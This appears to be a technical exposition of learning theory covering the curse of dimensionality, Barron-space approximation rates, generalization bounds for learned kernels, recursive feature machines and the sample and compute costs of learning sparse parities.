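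The examples have to supply those bits. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, one example carries at most about ε² bits of information about a bump of height ε. Learning most of the pattern therefore takes at least about (1/ε)^(d/s) / ε² = (1/ε)^(2+d/s) examples, the same order as for cell averages. More generally, Siegel and Xu (2021) note in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* that the metric entropy of a class can determine its minimax rate, the best worst-case rate any estimator can reach.

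Perfect measurements would remove the factor of 4 but not the exponential growth, because a bump in a cell with no examples would still go undetected. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, even computing the average of a function of d inputs with k bounded derivatives to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d/k) exact evaluations in the worst case. With one derivative and a hundred inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of evaluations by 2^100, or about 10^30.

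### Distances and local kernels

Many methods, including the nearest-neighbour classifier, replace the fixed cells with a neighbourhood around each new input. Local kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), give large weights to nearby examples and weights close to zero to distant ones. Stone's limit applies to these methods too, and the geometry of high-dimensional space shows how they fail.

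When inputs have many independent coordinates, all pairs of points are almost equally far apart. A squared distance is a sum of d terms, one for each coordinate, and the random variation in the terms largely cancels out. If the coordinates follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 random points is typically about 3% as far away as the average one. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 94% as far away. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the general result that, as d grows, the gap between the largest and smallest distances shrinks to zero relative to the smallest, provided the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

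Even the nearest neighbour is not close to the query point, so smoothness gives little reason to expect that its label is right. Changing the width σ of the Gaussian kernel doesn't solve the problem. A large σ gives all examples nearly the same weight, so the prediction is close to the overall average, while a small σ puts almost all the weight on the nearest neighbour. Fitting a separate width for each input can help, but the features are then no longer fixed in advance.

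However, distance alone does not make a problem hard. If seedling height hardly changes across the cube, a distant neighbour predicts it well. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) argue that methods relying only on smoothness are sensitive to the dimension or, more precisely, to how much the target function varies.

A checkerboard with ten squares along each of ten axes has ten billion squares. Squares that share a face have different colours, so a local method would guess wrongly from a square's neighbours and needs examples in practically every square. Yet the rule for the colours is short, since a point's colour depends only on whether its coordinates, each multiplied by ten and rounded down, add up to an even number. Bengio and colleagues point out that functions with many local variations may have low Kolmogorov complexity.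 They conclude that a non-local learner could learn such functions without very specific knowledge of the domain. One possibility is a learner that builds functions from reusable parts.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

The examples so far cover the whole cube, but real inputs may not. If a camera circles a seedling under constant light, each photograph may have a million pixels, but a single number, the camera's angle, determines all of them. So the photographs lie on a curve in a million-dimensional space.

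If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, only about (1/h)^k cells contain any of them, and the learner never has to predict in the rest. Repeating the calculation with k in place of d gives a mean squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+k)). With one derivative and a four-dimensional surface, halving the root-mean-squared error takes 64 times as much data, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or a million. Cell averages benefit from this even if the surface's location is unknown.

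If the inputs lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, only part of this benefit remains. Once the cells are smaller than the thickness of the layer of inputs around the surface, the number of occupied cells again grows with the full dimension d.

*Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two main approaches among the common ways theorists reduce the effect of dimension, which are to assume that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface and to make stronger assumptions about the function. Theorems that assume such a surface do not show that real data lie on one. The assumption is plausible for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, while most arrays of pixels look like static. This shows that photographs fill a small part of the space, but it does not show that this part has few dimensions.

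We can estimate k from data because, on a k-dimensional surface, doubling a small radius multiplies the number of pairs of examples within that distance by about 2^k. This method also suffers from the curse of dimensionality, so its estimates are most trustworthy when k is small. In forty dimensions, halving the radius cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 10^12. A million examples form only about 5 × 10^11 pairs, so even if every pair lies within the larger radius, fewer than one on average will lie within the smaller one.

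Even if the estimate of k is well below the number of pixels, it may still be too high. If photographs for some task lay on a thirty-dimensional surface, halving the error for a function with one derivative would take 2^32, or about four billion, times as much data. For a function with two derivatives, the factor would be 2^17, or about 130,000. A learner that succeeds on such a task with much less data must also be using some other property of the function.

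### Barron's class

A different approach is to restrict the function instead of the inputs. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, did so by limiting how much a function can oscillate. The Fourier transform writes a function as a combination of waves, each with a direction, a frequency and a size. Barron's constant C multiplies the size of each wave by its frequency and adds up the results:

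C = ∫ |ω|·|F(ω)| dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and F(ω) its size. Any mixture of waves of frequency 10 whose sizes add up to one has C = 10, whatever the number of inputs.

Barron approximated these functions with shallow networks of the form

c₀ + c₁·φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N·φ(a_N·x + b_N),

where φ is a sigmoid, a function that goes from 0 to 1. Each of the N units has its own direction a and offset b, so these are learned features. On a ball of radius r, some network with N units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/N. The root error is thus of order N^(−1/2), and the exponent does not depend on the dimension. For C = 10, r = 1 and a hundred inputs, 40,000 units guarantee a root error of 0.1. Such a network has about 4.1 million parameters, whereas a grid with only two cells along each axis has 2^100 cells.

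The proof uses random sampling. A function with finite C is a weighted average of infinitely many sigmoid units. If one draws N units at random in proportion to their weights, the average of the draws has an expected squared error of order 1/N in any dimension, as in integration with random points. At least one network must do as well as this expected error or better.

Fixed features can't match this. Suppose there are 2N orthogonal waves of unit length, meaning that none has any component along another. The combinations of N fixed features form an N-dimensional space, and the squared lengths of the waves' projections onto that space add up to at most N. On average, then, the features capture at most half of a wave's squared length, and for at least one wave they miss half or more. In d dimensions, the number of orthogonal waves of a given frequency grows exponentially with d. A fixed set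 of features has to cover all of them, while a network can adjust its units to the waves present in the function. Barron concluded that, in the worst case, the squared error of any N fixed features falls no faster than N^(−2/d).

Siegel and Xu later found the exact rates for a closely related class, often called the Barron space. It consists of weighted averages of units of the form max(0, a·x + b), with a limit on the total weight. For functions of d inputs, the root error is of order N^(−1/2−3/(2d)) for the best shallow network with N units and of order N^(−3/(2d)) for the best N fixed features. When d = 100, halving the error takes about 3.8 times as many units in a network but about 10^20 times as many fixed features.

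The amount of data needed also stays manageable. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* combines the approximation error, of order C²/N, with an estimation error of order (N·d/n)·log n for a network fitted to n examples. Choosing N to balance them gives a mean squared error of order C·((d/n)·log n)^(1/2). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the root mean squared error takes 16 times as much data in any dimension. That is more than the factor of 8 for a function of one input with one derivative, but far less than the factor of 4,096 for such a function of ten inputs.

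The dimension d can still affect the error through C, which is often exponentially large in d. Barron shows that a function with about d/2 + 2 continuous derivatives has a finite C on any bounded region, but C may still be large. Functions that depend only on the distance from a centre typically have an exponentially large C, although the Gaussian is an exception, with C at most √d. A large C is also a problem for fixed features, because Barron's lower bound on their error grows with C.

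The second difficulty is the search. Barron's theorem guarantees that a good network exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A lemma by Jones makes this easier by letting the learner add one unit at a time, fitting each to what the earlier units left unexplained. But each step still requires searching over d + 1 parameters. With ten inputs and 256 possible values for each parameter, there are 2^88 possible units at every step. Barron wrote in 1993 that no known algorithm could provably produce accurate estimates for this class in polynomial time. The curse had been avoided in terms of approximation accuracy, he wrote, "but not in terms of computational complexity".

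### Counting bits instead of parameters

Barron's comparison counts units and parameters. Mao and Xu argue that this makes networks look better than they are. Their most extreme example is the three-parameter formula mentioned earlier, which can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on an interval:

θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃·x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Combined with a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, which builds functions of many variables out of functions of one, the formula implies that a fixed number of parameters can approximate any continuous function in any dimension. By a count of parameters, the curse of dimensionality would not exist.

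The formula works by storing a table in θ₂. The rounding step divides the interval into K short pieces, where θ₃ controls K, and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on. The inner cosine turns each piece's number into a different value. Multiplying these values by a very large θ₂ gives angles that wrap many times around the circle and point in scattered directions. Because the values have no simple ratios to one another, for any K target angles there is some θ₂ that brings all K angles close to their targets at once. The outer cosine and θ₁ then turn the angles into the desired heights. But if each angle has to fall within a given tenth of the circle, only about one value of θ₂ in 10^K will work. Writing down θ₂ then takes about K digits, as many as a table with K one-digit entries.

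No method can approximate every function in a class to within error ε using fewer bits than the metric entropy of the class, which is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it. A method that stores a function in m bits can produce at most 2^m different functions, and the balls of radius ε around those functions must cover the class. This bound applies to tables, polynomials and networks.

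Mao and Xu apply this test to a range of methods. Polynomials come within a logarithmic factor of the limit for Sobolev classes, which consist of functions with r derivatives of limited average size. For the same classes, certain deep networks with N parameters have an error of order N^(−2r/d), which doubles the classical exponent of r/d. However, these networks are so sensitive to rounding that the construction uses bits per parameter in proportion to N². When the error is expressed in terms of total bits, the exponent drops to 2r/(3d), below the limit of r/d. A better construction might narrow the gap, as Mao and Xu acknowledge, but none can exceed the limit.

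One explanation for why Barron's rate does not depend on dimension is the small size of the function class, rather than the network. With m bits, the smallest possible error on the Barron space for units max(0, a·x + b) is of order m^(−1/2−3/(2d)), the same as the limit for a Sobolev class with (d + 3)/2 derivatives. For a hundred inputs, the Barron space is therefore about as small as a class of functions with 51.5 derivatives (Sobolev classes allow fractional ones). The earlier relation between entropy and data supports the same explanation, since halving the error multiplies the data needed by 2^(2+2d/(d+3)), which stays below 16 for any number of inputs.

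It is a theorem that no method can beat the metric entropy. The claim that networks have no inherent advantage needs qualification, because Mao and Xu compare different methods on different classes of similar size. Fixed features do as well as they say on the Sobolev class with (d + 3)/2 derivatives. Freezing the directions and offsets of the units and fitting only the outer weights gives an error there of the same order as a fully adjustable network achieves on the Barron space. But Siegel and Xu show that fixed features do far worse on the Barron space itself. The two classes need about the same number of bits but have different shapes, and a single set of N fixed features suits only one of them. A small class makes a fast rate possible, and adjustable features are one way to achieve that rate when the class is shaped like the Barron space.

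A good rate may still be of little practical use for other small classes. Functions with bounded mixed derivatives, taken up to twice in each variable at the same time, are nearly as small a class as functions with 2d ordinary derivatives. Sparse grids, which keep only some of the points of a full grid, approximate functions in this mixed-derivative class with an error of order N^(−2), ignoring powers of log N. Barron noted that the number of parameters in a similar method includes a factor of (log N)^(d−1), which rules the method out for ten or more inputs. This factor is about 36 million for N = 1,000 and ten inputs.

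Mao and Xu's argument doesn't address whether the functions people want to learn belong to any of these small classes. Barron saw reason for optimism because people in science and engineering often build functions from simpler ones by adding, multiplying and composing them, and these operations keep C finite. For example, a function that compares two d-bit integers has a C of at most 2πd(d + 1), and a decision tree with M nodes and d yes-or-no inputs has a C of at most πMd.

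Whether C stays moderate depends on the function. For example, suppose a function is the product of a hundred functions, each of a different input and each with C = 1. Barron's rule for products bounds the C of the whole product by 100 if the amplitudes of the waves in each factor add up to 1, but by about 6 × 10^31 if they add up to 2.

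## Tuning the parameters of a kernel

A Gaussian kernel with a single width gives every input the same influence on distance. Suppose a grower records 1,000 soil measurements for each sowing, and only five of them affect germination. The other 995 still add to every distance, so two sowings that agree on all five can look far apart. If each measurement has its own width, the learner can make the irrelevant widths so large that those measurements no longer affect the distance. But the learner then needs data to fit 1,000 kernel parameters.

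Kernels offer an unusually direct way to measure how much extra data a flexible feature map requires. The same method fits the predictor whether the kernel is fixed or tuned, so any extra data needed for tuning is due to the feature map's flexibility.

### Two families of adjustable kernels

The general Gaussian kernel is

K(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)ᵀA(x − z)),

where A is a symmetric d × d matrix that never makes the squared distance negative. Up to a constant factor, A is the inverse of a covariance matrix. A diagonal A gives each input its own width, and a zero on the diagonal removes that input altogether. The entries off the diagonal let the data decide which combinations of inputs count. If germination depends on total water, for example, A can measure distance by the sum of rainfall and irrigation and ignore how the total splits between them. A matrix of rank k can be written as UᵀU, where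 U has k rows. The kernel then reduces the d inputs to k weighted sums and applies an ordinary Gaussian kernel to those.

Multiple kernel learning starts instead from p ready-made kernels and fits only their weights:

K = μ₁K₁ + μ₂K₂ + … + μ_pK_p,

where the weights are usually non-negative and add up to one. Biologists have used such sums to combine several sources of information about the same proteins, with one kernel for each source. The features of the combined kernel are the features of all p kernels placed end to end, with each kernel's features multiplied by the square root of its weight.

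### What a margin costs and what tuning adds

A support vector machine is a linear predictor on the features of a kernel. It has a weight vector w of length at most one and predicts yes or no according to the sign of the inner product of w and the features. Training searches for a w that puts most examples on the correct side of zero by at least a margin γ. We can assume that K(x, x) is at most one, which is true of Gaussian kernels.

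For a fixed kernel with margin γ and n training examples, the test error exceeds the share of training examples that miss the margin by at most about √((1/γ²)/n), ignoring logarithms. This excess, called the estimation error, has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of features, so the guarantee holds even for kernels with infinitely many. A poorly chosen kernel weakens the guarantee by making the margin smaller. If irrelevant measurements dominate the distances, the best margin might be 0.01 instead of 0.1, which raises 1/γ² from 100 to 10,000.

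Srebro and Ben-David (2006), in *Learning Bounds for Support Vector Machines with Learned Kernels*, proved that when the learner also chooses the kernel from a family of pseudodimension D, the estimation error is at most of order

√((D + 1/γ²) / n),

again ignoring logarithms. The pseudodimension measures the richness of the family and is often close to its number of free parameters. For 1,000 separate widths it is at most 1,000. If tuning the widths raises the margin from 0.01 to 0.1, the sum D + 1/γ² is 1,100, compared with 10,000 for the fixed kernel. The tuned kernel then has the better guarantee, although the learner has far more candidates to choose from. If the fixed kernel already had a margin of 0.1, tuning would raise the sum from 100 to 1,100 for no benefit.

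### Counting parameters with the pseudodimension

The pseudodimension of a family of kernels is the largest number of input pairs that the family can shatter. The family shatters a set of pairs if we can choose a threshold for each pair such that, for every way of marking the pairs "above" or "below", some kernel in the family gives each pair a similarity on the marked side of its threshold. The pseudodimension extends the VC dimension from yes-or-no predictors to real-valued functions.

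A Gaussian kernel with one adjustable width has a pseudodimension of one, because widening the kernel raises the similarity of every pair of distinct inputs. If one width puts pair 1 above its threshold and pair 2 below its own, no other width can do the reverse, so this family of kernels cannot shatter two pairs.

The pseudodimension of the family of weighted sums of p kernels is at most p, because these sums lie in a p-dimensional vector space. For Gaussian kernels with a full matrix A, the pseudodimension is at most d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries of A, because the exponent is linear in those entries. Taking the exponential does not change this bound, since it preserves the order of the values.

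The low-rank case is harder because the exponent is quadratic in the entries of U. Srebro and Ben-David use a theorem of Warren that m quadratic polynomials in N variables can produce at most (8em/N)^N sign patterns. Here each pair of inputs gives one polynomial, and N = kd is the number of entries in U. Shattering m pairs requires all 2^m patterns, so 2^m is at most (8em/N)^N. They conclude that D is at most kd·log₂(8ekd).

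| Kernel family | Upper bound on D | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One width for all inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A width for each input | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| Matrix of rank 5 | 5d·log₂(40ed) | about 6,700 | about 83,700 |
| Full matrix | d(d + 1)/2 | 5,050 | 500,500 |

With 1,000 inputs, restricting the matrix to rank 5 lowers the bound about sixfold. With 100 inputs, the rank-5 formula gives a larger number than the 5,050 from the formula for full matrices. Because the rank-5 matrices are a subset of the full ones, 5,050 is a valid bound for both, and the restriction doesn't lower the bound. The rank-5 formula gives the smaller number only from about 138 inputs upward.

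This oddity comes from the last step of the proof. Solving Warren's inequality numerically, instead of simplifying it, gives D ≤ 7.32·kd. This bound is about 3,700 for 100 inputs and 36,600 for 1,000, so the restriction does help at both sizes. The bound is still more than seven times the number of entries in U.

### Why the two terms add

Suppose a family contains 2^20 kernels, and each kernel allows 2^30 predictors that differ noticeably on the data. The family then allows at most 2^50 predictors. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of this number, so choosing the kernel adds 20 bits to the 30 needed to choose a predictor.

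The families of kernels used in practice are infinite, so Srebro and Ben-David replace the counts with covering numbers. They first show that if two kernels differ by at most η on every pair of the n inputs, each predictor of one kernel has a counterpart for the other whose outputs on those inputs differ by at most √(nη). To cover all predictors to within ε, they then cover the family of kernels to within ε²/(4n), so that replacing a kernel with a nearby one in the cover changes a predictor's outputs by at most ε/2. For each kernel in the cover, they cover its predictors to within another ε/2.

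For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the kernels must match to within 2.5 × 10^−7. But a family of pseudodimension D can be covered this closely with at most (4en³/(ε²D))^D kernels. The logarithm of this bound is D times a logarithm, so halving the permitted difference adds only D ln 2 ≈ 0.69·D to it. For each kernel, the logarithm of the number of predictors needed for a cover is of order 1/ε², up to further logarithms. Setting ε to half the margin γ and adding the two logarithms gives the terms D and 1/γ².

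The same reasoning applies to other kinds of learned feature map. In dictionary learning, a program represents each signal as a combination of a few elements from a dictionary, and fits the dictionary to unlabelled examples. In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) cover the possible dictionaries with (4λ/ε)^N balls, where N is the number of entries in the dictionary and λ limits the total size of the coefficients. A dictionary of 256 elements for image patches of 8 × 8 pixels has 16,384 entries. With λ = 10 and patches scaled to length one, ten million patches bring the main term of their bound down to about 0.1. However, they note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best dictionary, and that even finding the best few elements for a given signal is NP-hard in general.

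### Earlier bounds, in which the terms multiply

Before 2006, the best bounds multiplied the number of kernels, p, by 1/γ², where γ is the margin, instead of adding the two. Lanckriet and colleagues showed in 2004 that the estimation error for a weighted sum of p kernels is at most of order √((p/γ²)/n). With 1,000 kernels and a margin of 0.1, the product is 100,000, while the sum is 1,100. Under the older bound, doubling the number of kernels doubled the data needed, even when 1/γ² was larger than p.

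The product comes from the method of proof. To turn Rademacher complexity (the ability to fit random labels) into a statement about margins, the proof multiplies the whole quantity by 1/γ, including the part due to the choice of kernel. A covering argument avoids this by counting the kernels separately.

Srebro and Ben-David showed that some of the older bounds, which appeared not to depend on the number of kernels, never guarantee an error rate below one, the maximum possible. A weight vector of length one can give an example a margin of γ only if the example's features have length at least γ, so K(x, x) must be at least γ². If a is the share of training examples that miss the margin, this makes the bound at least a + √(1 − a), which is never less than one.

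For some purposes, the sum is no better than a product. Ying and Campbell, in *Generalization Bounds for Learning the Kernel*, again obtain a product, but without the logarithms of the margin. For a Gaussian kernel with one adjustable width, D is one, so multiplying by D does not loosen the bound. They also consider the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise and which penalises an example in proportion to how far it falls short of the margin. For this loss, they calculate that the covering argument gives a bound on the gap between training and test performance that shrinks as n^(−1/4), whereas their own bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. Halving the bound would therefore take sixteen times as much data with the covering argument and four times as much with theirs.

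### From p kernels to log p

For weighted sums, even the additive term p is far too pessimistic. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels*, proved that when the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the estimation error is at most of order

√((ln p)/(γ²n)).

The logarithm multiplies the margin term here, but it is too small to matter much. With a margin of 0.2 and a million kernels, (ln p)/γ² is about 345, while p + 1/γ² is 1,000,025.

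The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of the class. Let S be the sum, over all pairs of the n inputs, of the kernel's value times the two inputs' random labels. The highest correlation any of that kernel's predictors can have with the labels is √S/n. For a weighted sum of kernels, S is the weighted average of the base kernels' values of S, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A mixture of kernels therefore fits random labels no better than the best single base kernel. For each base kernel, S is at most n on average, and values many times larger are exponentially rare, so the largest of p values is only of order n·ln p.

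With 36,000 examples, a margin of 0.2 and a failure probability of 1%, the full formula limits the estimation error to 0.24 for 200 kernels, 0.26 for 800 and 0.36 for a million. Cortes and colleagues compared this bound with test errors on images of handwritten digits. They built one kernel from each of 200 to 800 features and weighted each kernel by how strongly its feature correlated with the labels. The test error varied with the number of kernels as the formula predicts.

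They also evaluated the 2006 formula with all its constants. At the same margin, it stays above one for every sample size they plotted, up to 15 million examples, even with only ten kernels. In the ten-kernel case, almost all of that comes from a factor of 256 on the margin term, which is unrelated to tuning. The 2006 result is therefore better evidence of how the margin and tuning terms combine than of how many examples a real problem needs.

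Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2009), in *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices*, derive the same logarithm in a different way. They treat a weighted sum of kernels as a single list of features divided into groups, with a penalty that favours using few groups.

The limit on the total weight is essential. If the squares of the weights add up to one instead, the estimation error grows as p^(1/4), so the amount of data needed grows as √p. Cortes and colleagues use p identical kernels to show that this growth is unavoidable. Giving each kernel a weight of 1/√p satisfies the constraint, but the weighted sum is √p times the original kernel, so the constraint no longer keeps the predictors small.

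### What the bounds leave open

The logarithm is also unavoidable. Suppose each input is a list of p signs, and kernel number k compares only the k-th signs of two inputs. The class then contains the p rules that each output one of the signs, and their opposites. With p = 8, we can choose three inputs so that their eight coordinates run through all eight patterns of three signs. Whatever labels the three inputs receive, one coordinate matches them. In general, the class can label log₂ p inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least log₂ p. No learner can then guarantee an estimation error below the order of √((log p)/n).

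The margin in this example is one, so the example does not show that the logarithm has to multiply 1/γ². It also doesn't establish anything about matrices. Srebro and Ben-David believed that their sum had the correct form, up to logarithms, but wrote that this "remains to be proved". The figure of 500,500 for a full matrix is an upper bound, so a particular problem may need far fewer examples. Comparing the upper bounds for a fixed and a tuned kernel doesn't show how much the actual requirements differ.

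The bounds also do not show whether the family contains a kernel better than the obvious choice. *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009), an earlier version of the same work, mentions in its conclusion the "somewhat disappointing performance" of learned kernels in most experiments. *Learning Kernels*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, reports that the standard methods often do not significantly outperform a sum with equal weights.

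Equal weights lose little when many of the base kernels are useful. If only one is useful, equal weights shrink its features by a factor of √p, which multiplies its 1/γ² by p, so learning the weights should help much more. Mohri reports significant improvements from two alternatives: choosing weights by how well each kernel's similarities agree with the labels, and combining kernels non-linearly.

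The search for weights is manageable because the problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. With p kernels and n examples, a standard solver takes on the order of p·n³ steps. For 1,000 kernels and 10,000 examples, that is 10^15 steps, or about twelve days at a billion steps a second. Faster methods alternate between fitting the predictor and adjusting the weights. The convexity argument requires a kernel that is linear or concave in its parameters. A Gaussian kernel is neither in the entries of A, so a method that improves A step by step may stop at a matrix that is not the best.

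### One feature map for many tasks

If several tasks can use the same kernel, their data can be pooled to choose it. Suppose the grower has n examples for each of T plant species, and every species has its own germination rule. The covering argument now uses one cover for the kernels and a separate cover of predictors for each species. The logarithm of the total count is of order D + T/γ², and the grower has nT examples in all. Dividing gives an average estimation error of order

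√((D/T + 1/γ²) / n).

*Multi-task and Lifelong Learning of Kernels* (Pentina and Ben-David, 2016) proves this, again up to logarithms. For a full matrix on 1,000 inputs, D/T is at most 500,500 for one species, 5,005 for a hundred and about 50 for ten thousand. With a margin of 0.1, the margin term is 100 regardless of the number of species. With enough species, each one needs only about as many examples as it would if the right kernel were known in advance.

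The benefit depends on one kernel suiting all the tasks. The bound holds without that assumption, but it compares the result with the best single kernel, which may be poor. If half the species respond to moisture and the rest to acidity, a shared kernel has to keep both measurements, and the irrelevant one reduces the margin for every species. The guarantee also covers only the average over tasks, so a few unusual species could have high error while the average error stays low.

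Choosing a kernel that will work for species the grower has not yet seen is harder. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) set up the usual framework for this problem, in which tasks are drawn at random from an environment, just as examples are drawn at random from a task. Pentina and Ben-David adopt this framework and obtain an additional term that shrinks only as the number of tasks, T, grows. Reducing that term to about ε requires T to be of order D/ε². For 1,000 separate widths and ε = 0.1, this is about 100,000 species, even with the constants set to one and the logarithms ignored. More examples of the known species do not reduce this number, because they provide no information about how species differ.

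Baxter's results cover almost any shared class of predictors, but according to Pentina and Ben-David, this generality often makes it hard to work out the benefit in a particular setting. Later work studied more specific settings. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016) analysed shared feature maps and worked out, for linear classifiers, when sharing is better than learning each task separately. Kakade and colleagues put the weights for all tasks into one matrix, with a row for each task. A penalty that favours few non-zero columns suits tasks that use the same few features, while a penalty on the matrix's singular values is better suited to tasks that depend on the same few combinations of features.

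Pentina and Ben-David also extend the results to sums of at most k kernels chosen from a large collection. The pseudodimension of such a family grows with k but only logarithmically with the size of the collection. For ten kernels out of a million, it is at most a few hundred, which would come to about one per task if divided among a few hundred related tasks. Fine-tuning a language model relies on a similar reuse of features.

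### Recursive feature machines

A full matrix has too many entries to search without guidance, and the general bounds don't provide a way to find a good one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a simple procedure, the recursive feature machine, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The procedure estimates the matrix from the slopes of a predictor it has already fitted.

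The procedure usually starts with the identity matrix, which treats all inputs alike. It fits a predictor f to the data by kernel regression and computes the gradient of f at every training input, that is, the list of slopes of f with respect to each of the d inputs. It then forms the average gradient outer product,

M = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

and uses M, or often its matrix square root, in place of A in the next round. Entry (i, j) of M is the average product of the slopes for inputs i and j. Each round needs only one regression and one average, so there is no search over individual entries.

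Suppose seedling height equals rainfall plus irrigation, and a third measurement has no effect. If f is accurate, its gradient is (1, 1, 0) everywhere, so M has ones in the four entries for rainfall and irrigation and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance between two seedlings is then the squared difference in their total water. The kernel therefore doesn't depend on the third measurement or on how the total is split between rainfall and irrigation. Using a separate width for each measurement could not have removed the dependence on the split.

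Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that knowing the true matrix can greatly reduce the data needed. If the target is a polynomial of degree q that depends on only r directions, regression with a suitable fixed kernel on the transformed inputs needs on the order of r^q examples. For r = 3 and q = 4 this is 81, whereas a fixed kernel on 100 untransformed inputs needs on the order of 100^4, or 100 million. But this result assumes that the matrix is already known, and the procedure is supposed to find it. If accurate slopes required an accurate predictor, the learner would still need the 100 million examples.

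Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that kernel regression can reveal the directions a target depends on with fewer examples than it needs to predict the target accurately. With too few examples to learn the whole target, kernel regression mainly learns its low-degree part. If that part involves all the relevant directions, the predictor's slopes can reveal them even when its predictions are poor. For example, if a target of degree four depends on three combinations of 100 inputs, and its quadratic part involves all three, finding the directions takes on the order of 100^(2+δ) examples, where δ can be any number between zero and one. For δ = 0.5 that is 100,000, a thousandth of the number needed for accurate prediction. The learner can then project the inputs onto the three directions and fit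 the rest of the target in three dimensions.

The theorem applies in the limit of many inputs with a fixed number of hidden directions, when the inputs are random lists of +1 and −1 and no single input dominates the directions. It does not guarantee that a direction will be found if the low-degree part of the target misses it. It also covers only a single regression with a fixed kernel, not the repeated rounds. In experiments with the full procedure, Zhu and colleagues found that it identified the directions well before its prediction error became small, and that later rounds improved the predictions.

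Other tests show that recursive feature machines do not simply discard irrelevant inputs. *On Feature Scaling of Recursive Feature Machines*, a 2023 technical report, describes experiments that added columns of random noise to a regression data set. As the number of noise columns grew, the error after training fell, then rose, then fell again. The machines have also lagged behind neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to close that gap.

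## Choosing which inputs matter

If only five of 1,000 soil measurements affect germination, a good feature map uses only those five. Identifying them takes few examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible subsets. The search is fast when each relevant input has some effect on the label by itself. It can be much harder when only the complete subset has any connection with the label, because a partly correct guess then predicts the label no better than a wrong one.

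### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a list of d random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of k particular bits are set. The learner knows k but not which bits determine the label. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as "statistically easy but computationally hard".

With d = 100 and k = 5 there are 75,287,520 possible subsets. The parity of a wrong subset differs from the true label when the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets contain an odd number of 1s. For random bits this happens half the time, so a wrong subset labels all n examples correctly with probability 2^−n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one wrong subset does so is at most 75,287,519/2^n. This is 7% for 30 examples and 3.5% for 31, so 31 examples are enough to single out the right subset with at least 95% confidence.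 No method can manage with many fewer, because the labels of 26 examples can form only 67 million patterns, enough to identify at most 89% of the subsets.

The simplest search is enumeration, which tries every subset until one fits.

| Relevant bits out of 100 | Subsets | Examples needed | Enumeration at a billion subsets a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 million | 31 | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 49 | 4.8 hours |
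| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 74 | 17,000 years |

Going from 10 relevant bits to 20 takes about half as many examples again, but it makes the search 31 million times as long.

Enumeration still works when some labels are wrong. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the true subset agrees with about 90% of them and every other subset with about 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 265 examples are enough to pick out the true subset from all 75 million, again with 95% confidence.

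### Solving equations instead of searching

Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits much faster. Each bit i has an unknown sᵢ that equals 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if not. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, if only bits 2, 5 and 9 are set and the label is "odd", then s₂ + s₅ + s₉ = 1. Gaussian elimination adds equations together to cancel unknowns, which takes about d³ steps, or a million for 100 bits. The time doesn't depend on k, so the 20-bit parity that would take 17,000 years by enumeration takes a fraction of a second.

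Elimination needs more examples because it ignores the limit on k and considers all 2^100 subsets. The same union bound shows that 105 examples are enough. With only 31, the equations have at least 2^69 solutions, and the learner must find the one with exactly five ones. Chen, Shu and Zhou write in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) that they know of no polynomial-time method for k = log d that works when the number of noiseless examples grows more slowly than d.

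Elimination fails when labels are noisy, because a single wrong label produces a false equation and each addition spreads the error to other equations. With 100 bits, the learner can draw 100 examples, solve as if all the labels were right, and try again if the solution fails on further examples. If 10% of labels are wrong, a batch of 100 is free of errors about once in 38,000 attempts, which is still practical. With 1,000 bits, an error-free batch comes up about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts. The time grows roughly as e^(ηd), where η is the share of wrong labels and d is the number of bits. Enumerating the five-bit subsets of 1,000 bits takes only 2.3 hours, so enumeration, though slower than elimination without noise, is the better method for sparse parities with noise.

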